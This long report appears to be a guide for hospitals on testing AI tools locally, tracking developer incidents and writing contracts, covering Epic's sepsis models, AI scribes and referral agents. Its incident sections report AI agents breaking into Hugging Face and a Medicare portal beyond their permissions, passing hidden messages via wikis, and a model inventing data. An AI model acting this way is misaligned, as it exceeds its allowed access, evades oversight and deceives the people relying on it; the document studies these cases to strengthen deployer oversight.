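The model looks better than Epic claimed under the most generous method and does no better than chance under the strictest. The strictest method may be too harsh, because it leaves the model with less data about each patient and because an order for a blood test doesn't prove that the doctor suspected sepsis. But a hospital buys an early warning tool to find patients its doctors have not yet noticed, so the last row comes closest to what the hospital needs to know.

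The definition probably explains only part of the gap between 0.83 and 0.63, because the patients differed too. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, in which the same version of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

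### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, objecting that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic said this threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on a ward would need a higher one. It also complained to the Pew Charitable Trusts, a research organisation, that the Michigan team had not calibrated the model for its own patients and had ignored two published studies of the product (Pew, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*).

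Epic was right that each hospital has to choose its own threshold, but a different choice could not have raised the AUC above 0.63, because the AUC covers all possible thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more patients. Michigan's threshold of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

Epic also argued that the model would probably have flagged 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is a benefit, and possibly a large one for some of those patients. There was about one such patient for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert, and whether that is worth the staff's time depends on how many staff a hospital has.

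The company released a second version in 2022. It had begun work on this version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study's criticism can't have been the original reason for the update. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis based on infection and organ failure. Hospitals can also train the new version on their own records before using it.

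Wong and colleagues tested the second version in four health systems, all of which had trained it locally, and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results largely supported the developer's claim. The new version performed better than the old one at every site.

Even so, a hospital could not have used the developer's figure to choose its alert threshold. To catch 60 percent of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. At the thresholds that caught 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, so false alarms were still a heavy burden.

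### Other models and other hospitals

The sepsis model was not the only Epic product to do worse outside the company's tests. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. For five kinds of prediction there were enough studies to calculate an average AUC:

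| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Average in outside studies | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (mainly the first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

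Epic's figure for the deterioration model was almost exactly right on average, but hospitals' results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The lowest result came from a small group of COVID-19 patients. A developer's claim can therefore be accurate on average and still be a poor forecast for one deployer. Patel and colleagues add that hospitals may be less likely to publish disappointing results, which would make the true averages lower than those reported.

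In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies had examined its first-generation models. It also agreed that such tools benefit from local validation and said it already tells customers this. A hospital can hardly cite a developer's figures as a reason to skip a local check that the developer itself recommends.

Results from other developers are mixed. *Sepsis Watch*, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, performed well at another health system, Summa Health. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on 205,005 encounters at four Summa emergency departments and found AUCs from 0.906 to 0.960 (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine*). Duke researchers took part, so the test was not fully independent, and it used records from 2020 and 2021 rather than a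 live trial. It still shows that a model can keep its accuracy in a new place, though Summa could not have known this beforehand without testing the model.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a commercial model performed worse in two emergency departments of a children's health system than its vendor had reported. But after the health system introduced the model, with an alert that led staff to gather and discuss the patient, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. Antibiotics came about 10 minutes sooner, a borderline result, and deaths fell from 6 to 4 percent, which could have been chance. The study compared two periods and did not assign patients at random, so other changes at the hospitals may explain some of the improvement. The health system would have been wrong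 to rely on the vendor's accuracy figure, but rejecting the tool because it fell short of that figure would perhaps also have been a mistake.

### Defining the outcome and running the tool silently

A deployer starts a local test by deciding what counts as a correct answer, and this choice can change the results. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.94 under Medicare's definition of sepsis, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's. The number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

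The hospital should choose its definition of sepsis, the moment when sepsis counts as having begun, and the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise staff who like the product can pick whichever definition makes it look best. Someone also has to check that the computer applies the definition properly. Dutta and colleagues did this by reading 35 randomly chosen patient records.

The next step is a silent trial, also called shadow mode. The tool runs on real patients in real time, but clinicians don't see its output and continue their usual screening. Mass General Brigham ran its trial for five and a half months in 2024, after training the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters. The trial gave the group a good estimate of how the alerts would perform if switched on. At one possible threshold, the model caught 82 percent of Sepsis-3 cases, and staff would have had to evaluate about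 nine patients for each case found.

A test on old records costs less, but those records may contain results that reached the computer hours after a doctor would have needed them. In a test after launch, staff who see the alerts may order cultures and antibiotics because of them. Under Sepsis-3, those orders help determine whether a patient counts as having sepsis, so an alert can appear correct partly because of the treatment it prompted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, which they could not run silently because the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

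*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for silent trials in health care. An international group called Project CANAIRI is writing some, and its leader would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Meanwhile, hospitals can copy each other. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS hospital that used a period in shadow mode to choose its AI tool's settings and prepare the safety case that NHS rules require.

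### How many cases a local test needs

The hospital can now compare its results with the developer's claim, using the same measure and, as far as possible, the same definition. Whether the comparison means much depends on how many true cases the trial has collected. Suppose the developer claims a sensitivity of 80 percent and the hospital wants to measure its own to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The standard formula is:

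n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.05, n is about 246.

That is 246 patients who really have sepsis, because only they can show how many cases the tool catches. If 7 percent of admitted patients have sepsis, the hospital needs about 3,500 admissions. The number rises quickly when the condition is rarer:

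| Patients who have the condition | Patients needed for a margin of 5 points | Patients needed for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | About 3,500 | About 900 |
| 2% | About 12,300 | About 3,100 |
| 0.34%, as in the paediatric study | About 72,000 | About 18,000 |

The wider margin requires only 62 true cases, which is often enough to expose a bad claim. If the tool caught 33 percent of cases, as Epic's first version did at Michigan, the hospital would expect it to find about 20 of the 62. At the claimed 80 percent, it would expect about 50. A small hospital can therefore detect a large shortfall much sooner than it can measure a small one.

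Small numbers of cases are an obstacle, though. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly rural American hospitals. Together they recorded 102 cases of sepsis during the trial, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. They would have needed about 13 months to reach 246 cases, and each alone would have needed roughly twice as long.

The formula also assumes that the hospital knows which patients had sepsis. If the hospital's definition mislabels one patient in five, including more admissions will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the error caused by the wrong labels.

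### Groups of patients

An overall figure can hide poor results for the patients who matter most. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters. Two thirds of the patients had gone home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis, so many were probably easy for the model to rank low. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for three quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was only 0.75.

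The hospital should therefore choose which patient groups to check based on how it will use the tool. If it wants alerts for intensive care, it needs results from intensive care, where Dutta and colleagues found that the model performed worse than on ordinary wards. It should also compare results by patients' age, sex, ethnicity and language.

To check whether a tool is fair to different groups of patients, a deployer needs enough true cases in each group. Mass General Brigham had only 36 sepsis cases among patients it recorded as multiracial or of another race. With so few cases, an estimated sensitivity of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence that the tool is fair to these patients.

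A model can also have the same AUC for two groups and still miss more cases in one of them. This can happen if it ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group lower scores throughout, and the hospital applies a single threshold to both. The hospital has to compare the two groups' missed cases and false alarms at the threshold it plans to use.

### How staff use the tool

The hospital needs a limited live trial to learn what clinicians will do with an alert, since a silent trial can't show this. The trial could run on perhaps one ward, with a way to switch the tool off. The hospital can measure how often staff open the alerts, how soon they examine the patient, and whether treatment starts earlier than before. It should also count unnecessary antibiotics and tests, since a tool can have good sensitivity and still cause these harms.

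The workflow can matter as much as the model. MetroHealth in Cleveland ran a trial that combined Epic's sepsis warning with a team procedure for responding to the alerts. The combination worked well enough that the hospital ended the trial early and turned the warnings on for every patient in the emergency department. This is the vendor's account, given by Epic's director of nursing in an interview with Siwicki, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*. But she gave much of the credit to MetroHealth's staff, which is one reason another hospital can't assume the same result.

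Some problems appear only when staff use the system in their daily work. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurred within the next 12 hours. A hospital can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which spares nurses many interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Only a trial on a busy ward will show whether staff still respond to the twentieth alert.

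### Scribes and other generative tools

A hospital can check an AI sepsis tool's results against whether each patient met the chosen definition of sepsis. A clinical note has no single correct version to check against, because two good doctors would write up the same consultation differently. A hospital testing an AI scribe therefore has to define what counts as an error. It might count invented symptoms, omitted symptoms, wrong doses and statements attributed to the wrong person, and record separately which errors could have harmed the patient.

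Clinicians then check a random sample of notes against the recordings, without knowing whether a person or the scribe wrote each one. Including human notes makes the comparison fair, because tired doctors leave things out too. The sample should include enough difficult consultations, such as those with interpreters, even if they are few overall.

Two people should mark the same notes independently, and the hospital should look closely at how well they agree. Suppose each reviewer marks 10 of 100 notes as faulty, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Even if each had picked 10 at random, they would agree on about 82. They flagged only five of the same notes, and each flagged another five that the other passed. With that much disagreement, the hospital needs clearer rules for what counts as an error before it can compare its error rate with the developer's.

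Another AI model can review far more notes than clinicians can. The hospital would first have to test that model on notes that people had already reviewed, including some with known errors. It should also not rely only on the model that wrote the notes, because that model might miss the kinds of mistakes it makes.

### Agents

An agent changes things as it works, so a hospital should judge both the outcome and the steps the agent took to reach it. For the overnight agent that turns clinic notes into referrals, a test case passes if the right patient has the right appointment, the letter matches the clinic note, and nothing else in the records has changed. The last condition is easy to forget, but it is needed because an agent can book an appointment correctly after moving another patient's.

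There may be several acceptable ways to complete a task, and the same agent may take a different one each time. The hospital should run important cases more than once and list forbidden actions in advance, such as opening the records of unrelated patients. A run that includes a forbidden action fails, even if it reaches the right result.

Silent trials are harder with agents. The hospital can let the agent draft letters and propose bookings while staff do the real work, then compare the agent's output with theirs. But the booking system never responds to a proposed booking, so the agent doesn't have to deal with what would have happened next, such as a clinic rejecting the referral. A test copy of the booking system can supply responses, although the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

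The hospital can close some of this gap by letting the agent work live with a person approving each action. Staff record every correction, and the hospital gives the agent more freedom one type of action at a time. A month without corrections is some evidence against common errors, but it can't rule out rare ones. The hospital should also include a few deliberately wrong proposals to test whether the person approving them is still reading, because otherwise the lack of corrections is weak evidence.

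### What small hospitals can share

Many hospitals do few of these checks. Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals, state that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. Hospitals also don't always change models after poor results are published. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations used the second version of its sepsis model in real time, while more than 100 still used the first. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine practice.

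Lack of capacity explains some of this. Patel and colleagues want hospitals to budget for full local studies and continued monitoring, but a small hospital may have no data analyst to carry them out. It may also have too few patients. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for training its second version locally. The two critical access hospitals in Massachusetts would together need about 17 months to collect that many.

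Small deployers can share much of the preparation. A group of hospitals could agree on one definition of sepsis, one set of error rules for clinical notes and one program to analyse the results. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study each analysed their own patients by the same method and pooled only the results, so no patient data left any site. A group testing scribes could share scripted consultations and recordings made by actors, which contain no real patient data.

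Pooling also gives a larger sample. Four hospitals with 62 cases each have 248 in total, enough to measure their combined sensitivity to within about 5 points. But the combined figure can be misleading if the hospitals differ, and the wide range of results for Epic's models suggests that they often will. Each hospital should look at its own result first, even if its sample is only large enough to detect a large shortfall.

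The test of how staff use the tool is the hardest to share, because it concerns one hospital's nurses, rotas and wards, but it also needs the least statistical expertise. A small clinic can track what happens to its first 50 alerts, or compare its first 50 AI-written notes with the recordings, and find out whether staff have time to check them.

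## Incident reports, change notices and when to stop relying

A hospital's local tests show how one version of an AI tool worked on its wards during one period. A month later the integrator may move the product to another model, or the developer may discover that a score it published was wrong. The hospital can notice some changes itself, for instance if clinicians start correcting more of an AI scribe's notes. But it can't notice a withdrawn test result, or an attack that a model carried out from the developer's research systems. It can keep relying on the developer's claims about such things only if someone keeps it informed.

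### What a deployer needs to hear about

Five kinds of news can undermine a claim that a deployer has accepted:

- incidents, in which a model or its safeguards failed and caused harm
- near misses, in which someone caught a fault before it did harm, or the deployer was lucky
- withdrawn test results, including scores from a test environment that turned out to be faulty
- model changes, such as a new version, a new filter or a retirement date for the current version
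- safety policy changes, which alter the rules the developer follows when it decides whether to release a model.

The deployer needs to receive a change notice before any planned change to a model, its safeguards or the developer's safety policy takes effect.

Near misses are the easiest incidents for developers to keep quiet about, because usually nobody outside knows of them. Yet a deployer can learn a lot from one. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that OpenAI had asked for earnings figures. When the model couldn't retrieve them, it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source. A hospital with an overnight referral agent could test for this in an afternoon by removing a blood result from a fictional patient's record and checking whether the agent invents one for the referral letter.

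A clinic that receives 40 notices a week will soon stop reading them, so sending deployers everything would not help. A useful notice identifies the affected versions and the published claim that no longer holds, which lets the clinic compare that claim with the ones in its own safety file.

### Who gets the reports, and how fast

Three sets of rules require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents quickly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets four deadlines according to the type of harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, each set one main deadline.

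| Rule | Type of incident | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |
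| SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent cases, an authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident covered by the act | 72 hours | New York State |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns of the incident, not when it happens. The EU code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Most of SB 53's incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about, so an AI scribe that invents symptoms would rarely qualify.

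None of these reports goes to deployers. California will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027, but a hospital probably could not match them to a product it uses. In the code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, developers recognise that cooperating with companies further down the chain "may involve" agreements to share safety information, but the chapter does not require such agreements.

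A few other laws do require someone to tell the deployer. If a high-risk system no longer complies with the AI Act, Article 20 requires its provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and, where applicable, inform deployers. Like the act's other high-risk duties, this one does not apply yet. European data protection law already requires a company that handles personal data for a hospital to report a breach of that data to the hospital without undue delay. The new Colorado law, if the courts let it take effect, will require developers to notify deployers of material updates.

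These duties leave large gaps. If a developer finds that its model hides failed tasks, but no personal data has leaked and the product isn't high-risk, a European hospital using the model may have no legal right to be told. The hospital would then have to negotiate that right in a contract or depend on what the developer chooses to publish.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Two OpenAI cases from the summer of 2026 show how far a deployer can depend on voluntary reporting. The first involved Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance system. The government has since tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to build a detailed timeline. Together with OpenAI's own statements, they give this sequence:

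- 18 June (19 June in Australia): During internal training and evaluation, an experimental OpenAI model is researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. It gains access to non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal.
- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public.
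- 11 September: Staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident.
- 24 September: The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it.
- 28 September: OpenAI publishes an account and an apology.

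OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records, and the Australian government rated the impact as low. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese still thought OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the incident and another four to report it. A deadline like those in the EU code would have shortened only the reporting time. Even if OpenAI had reported the incident the day it found it, Services Australia would have learned of it about eight weeks late. A deployer should therefore ask how a developer looks for incidents as well as how fast it reports them.

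The first notice was also wrong, or at least incomplete. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys). A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes a statement of 28 September in which OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned this only after it sent the email. Either way, anyone who took the first notice as final would have had no reason to change a password.

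Services Australia's security staff kept searching their own logs to check whether the model had done anything beyond what OpenAI described. A hospital can do the same after an incident if it has kept its logs and can read them without the supplier's permission.

Some of the delay occurred on the Australian side. OpenAI's email reached the agency on a Thursday, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. A hospital will gain little from negotiating fast notice if the notice goes to a shared inbox. It should give the supplier the name of someone who can restrict the tool, and a second name for weekends.

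In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it should have handled its response better. It has expanded its monitoring and blocked live internet access in these research environments, where models now see stored copies of web pages. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he also promised immediate notification and regular updates, and supported mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so it may find more old incidents.

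Services Australia was not a customer of OpenAI in this case. Customers might hear sooner, because they have contracts and can take their business elsewhere. But the case gives a hospital little reason to assume that customers do hear sooner.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the second case, the victim went public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) record several earlier signs of trouble:

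| Date | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have | The significance did not become clear to the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
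| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an internal service had been compromised | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in | OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own agents |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping evaluations |
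| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in | It informed Hugging Face, and went public on 21 July |

Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June in that it raised an alert and people investigated. The failure came afterwards, when staff judged that the run could continue and nobody connected the warning signs from May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. For a deployer, this is process evidence. It suggests that asking who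 can stop a run at night, and what they have stopped so far, is more useful than asking whether the developer monitors its agents.

Once OpenAI knew, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later, but it took about four weeks to tell Services Australia. This may be because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and people were looking for the culprit, while nobody else knew about the Medicare portal incident. OpenAI was also searching an enormous number of old runs in August, which takes time. But if publicity made the difference, a deployer should expect the slowest reports about incidents it can't discover any other way.

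OpenAI's changes include more isolated test environments, tighter control over internet access and model weights, more computing power for monitoring models' written reasoning, and a central process for responding to incidents. The company also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so their review leaves out the warnings of May and June. OpenAI had other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate key findings, but most of the public information about how staff handled the early alerts still comes from OpenAI.

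### OpenAI's timetable for disclosure

In another case, OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, after a news report that they had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of this (Fortune, 2026).

Eleven days later OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for cases in which a model acts against its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, with no fixed deadline for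 complex cases.

That exception could cover many of the cases deployers most need to know about. OpenAI placed the Hugging Face attack in the track without a deadline, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Leaving the date open can make sense when outsiders are involved, because a hasty announcement could reveal a weakness that the victim has not yet repaired. Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the Medicare incident without mutual consent. But a company can privately warn the people affected before it publishes a report, and a deployer should ask for a written commitment to do so.

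The framework is still better than what came before. OpenAI admits that its earlier disclosures were ad hoc, and that it often held findings back until it could combine several or add them to a new model's system card. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* names Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI as other companies that reported incidents months afterwards, and quotes OpenAI's remark that the industry has no common disclosure standard.

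Deployers shouldn't treat the number of published cases as a failure rate. OpenAI warns that the reports describe single instances. A developer that searches harder and publishes more will also look worse than one that publishes little, so a hospital that bought from the company with the fewest reports might well pick the one with the weakest monitoring.

### When a hosted model changes without notice

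A deployer that uses a model on the developer's servers can't see whether the model has changed. Many developers let customers "pin" a dated version, so that a new release doesn't replace it automatically. Pinning keeps the model's weights fixed, but the developer can still change a filter or the software that runs the model, and will eventually retire the version.

Anthropic documented such a case in September 2025. Three overlapping faults in its infrastructure had lowered the quality of Claude's answers for several weeks, although customers were requesting the same models by the same names. One fault, which began on 5 August, initially sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August. Another fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese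 characters into answers to English questions.

Users complained before Anthropic understood the cause. The company said its evaluations had missed the decline in Claude's performance, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and it promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the live service. Anthropic had not decided to change anything, so it could not have sent a change notice even if a contract had required one.

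A deployer can look for such changes with a fixed test set. A hospital might save 200 made-up referral cases with agreed correct outcomes, then run them at launch and at regular intervals afterwards, using the same settings each time. Since the cases never change, a drop in the score suggests that the product has changed, although it could also be due to chance because a model can answer the same question differently on different days.

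Suppose the referral agent passes 190 cases at launch and 176 a month later. The hospital should look at the individual cases as well as the totals. Say that 18 cases went from pass to fail and four from fail to pass, so 22 changed. If the product had stayed the same, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance of 18 or more of the 22 being new failures would be:

(7,315 + 1,540 + 231 + 22 + 1) / 2²² ≈ 0.002

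That is about two in 1,000, so the hospital has good reason to restrict the agent and call the integrator. The figure is correct only if the cases are independent. It also helps to run the set twice on the first day, to see how many results differ when nothing has changed.

Intermittent faults are harder to catch. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests, a run of 200 single-request cases would include fewer than two affected ones on average, and the model might answer those correctly anyway. At 16 percent it would include about 32, but only if the hospital ran the test during that hour. Running 30 cases every day gives a better chance of noticing a short fault than running 200 once a week. The hospital should also count how often staff correct the agent's work, because that covers every hour the agent is in use.

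A test set becomes less useful over time because the hospital's patients and referral forms change, and because an integrator that has seen the cases may tune its product to pass them. The hospital can keep the cases private and add new ones each year, while scoring the original set separately so that it can still compare results with those from launch.

### When the safety policy changes

A developer can also change its process without changing any model. Anthropic did so on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy sets the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. Semafor reported that month that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant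 lead over its competitors.

Suppose a bank had written in its risk file that it could accept new Claude models because Anthropic would stop before building one it couldn't make safe. That reason no longer held after 24 February, when Anthropic changed its policy. Claude's test results were as good as the day before, so a bank that watched only for model changes would have missed the policy change. Published ratings go out of date in the same way. SaferAI's December 2025 score for Anthropic applies to the older policy.

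The rewrite also added safety roadmaps and risk reports, which Anthropic publishes and outsiders can criticise, as METR did with the February report. Deployers now have more information but no longer have the pledge to pause. Some people think that pledge was worth less than it seemed, because a pause by one company would have done little good if less careful rivals had carried on. But the bank had relied on what Anthropic would do, and a risk report, however frank, doesn't commit the company to stopping.

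The effect on most deployers is limited. A hospital that relies on Anthropic only for the accuracy of a pinned model can continue to do so. A hospital that accepts new versions automatically because it trusts the release process should start testing each one before use.

Deployers have to check for policy changes themselves, because the rules require developers to publish changes but not to notify deployers directly. SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish a materially changed safety framework with a justification. The EU code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. Someone at the bank could check both every quarter in a few minutes.

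### What to put in the contract

A contract can supply much of the information that the law doesn't. Most hospitals buy from an integrator, which will often say it can't make promises about a model it doesn't own. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, gives the usual reasons. Integrators buy access on the developer's standard terms and can't realistically negotiate them. They don't know when the developer will adjust, restrict or retire a model, and they often find out at the same time as everyone else. They can't see the training data, test every possible output or explain why the model produced a particular one.

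The article accepts some of this but compares it with an argument from the early years of cloud computing. Companies that ran their software on another firm's servers wanted to treat a server failure like a power cut, as nobody's fault. Their customers objected that these companies had chosen the servers and charged for the whole service. The companies eventually covered the risk through backup systems, insurance or higher prices.

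The article acknowledges that the comparison is limited. Everybody notices when a server fails because the service stops, but when a developer adjusts the model behind an agent, the service keeps running even though the agent's decisions may change. An integrator has good reason not to guarantee every decision, but it can still promise that the agent will follow an agreed workflow, stay within its permissions, keep records and meet a measured standard.

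A hospital buying the overnight referral agent could ask its integrator for these terms:

- a list of the claims the hospital relies on, with the version and test behind each
- a first notice within two working days of learning about an incident, near miss or withdrawn result that affects a listed claim, followed by weekly updates
- any relevant notice from the developer, passed on within one working day
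- 30 days' warning of a planned model change, with an explanation of its likely effect and time to test the new version beside the old one
- the right to reduce the agent's permissions or suspend it until the new version passes, without paying for the suspended service
- access to the agent's logs for the hospital's own investigations
- a refund and help with moving to another product if the agent can't meet the agreed standard again.

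The periods are only examples, and some need exceptions. A 30-day wait would be harmful if the developer had to close a dangerous security hole, so the integrator should be free to install an urgent fix at once and explain it afterwards. The integrator can't give 30 days' warning if the developer gives it only ten. It could instead promise to pass on whatever warning it gets and let the hospital suspend the agent in the meantime.

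Large customers may be able to get direct rights from the developer, such as audit access, as the Mondaq article suggests. A single clinic probably can't. It could join a purchasing group, or choose a product whose standard terms include change notices. If a supplier refuses all of these terms, the clinic should assume it will hear nothing, and use the tool only for work in which its own staff would notice a failure.

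### Triggers for restricting, retesting or withdrawing

A hospital should decide in advance which events will make it act, because after months of smooth running staff will find reasons to wait. The mildest response is to stop relying on one claim and continue with the product. If OpenAI withdrew a score for the accuracy of referral letters, for example, the hospital could have staff check every letter until it had evidence of its own. Other events call for more:

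| Event | What the hospital does | What lets it return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator announces a new model | Keeps the old version if possible, and retests | The new version meets the original pass mark |
| The fixed test set shows a clear, unexplained drop | Has staff approve every action | Someone finds the cause, and the score recovers |
| The developer withdraws a result the hospital relied on | Narrows the use or makes its own check | New evidence supports the claim |
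| The same model causes a serious incident elsewhere | Removes the permissions involved | The hospital has tested that its own limits would stop a repeat |
| The developer weakens a safety policy the hospital relied on | Stops accepting new versions automatically | The hospital has other grounds for each version |
| The agent takes a forbidden action, or a patient comes to harm | Switches the agent off and informs the supplier and any authority the law requires | The cause is known and repaired, and a full retest succeeds |
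| The supplier misses agreed notices repeatedly | Stops relying on its incident reporting and looks for a replacement | The supplier shows that it has fixed its process |

The person on duty must be able to take the first step without waiting for a committee, though restarting can require more signatures. Letting one person act makes false alarms more likely, but a night of manual approvals does much less harm than a night of wrong bookings.

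If the hospital can't manage without the agent, it will be tempted to ignore the triggers, so it needs a fallback way of doing the work when the agent is off. Suppose the agent handles 50 referrals a night and a clerk needs 12 minutes for each. Doing one night's work by hand takes ten hours, so the hospital needs two clerks for five hours each, every day, until the agent is back on. If it has cut those posts because the agent made them unnecessary, it has no fallback, even if its plan describes one.

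A second AI product can serve as a fallback, but the hospital should ask which model it runs on. If both integrators use the same developer's model, a fault in that model could disable both products at the same time.

The hospital should test the fallback while the agent is still working well. Every few months it could switch the agent off for a night without warning the clerks. It would then check how many referrals they finished by noon, whether they could still use the booking screens, and whether they could tell which referrals the agent had left half done. If they finished only 30 of the 50, the hospital would have to find more staff or take some work away from the agent, starting with the urgent referrals, where delay is most harmful.

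## Three deployment decisions worked through

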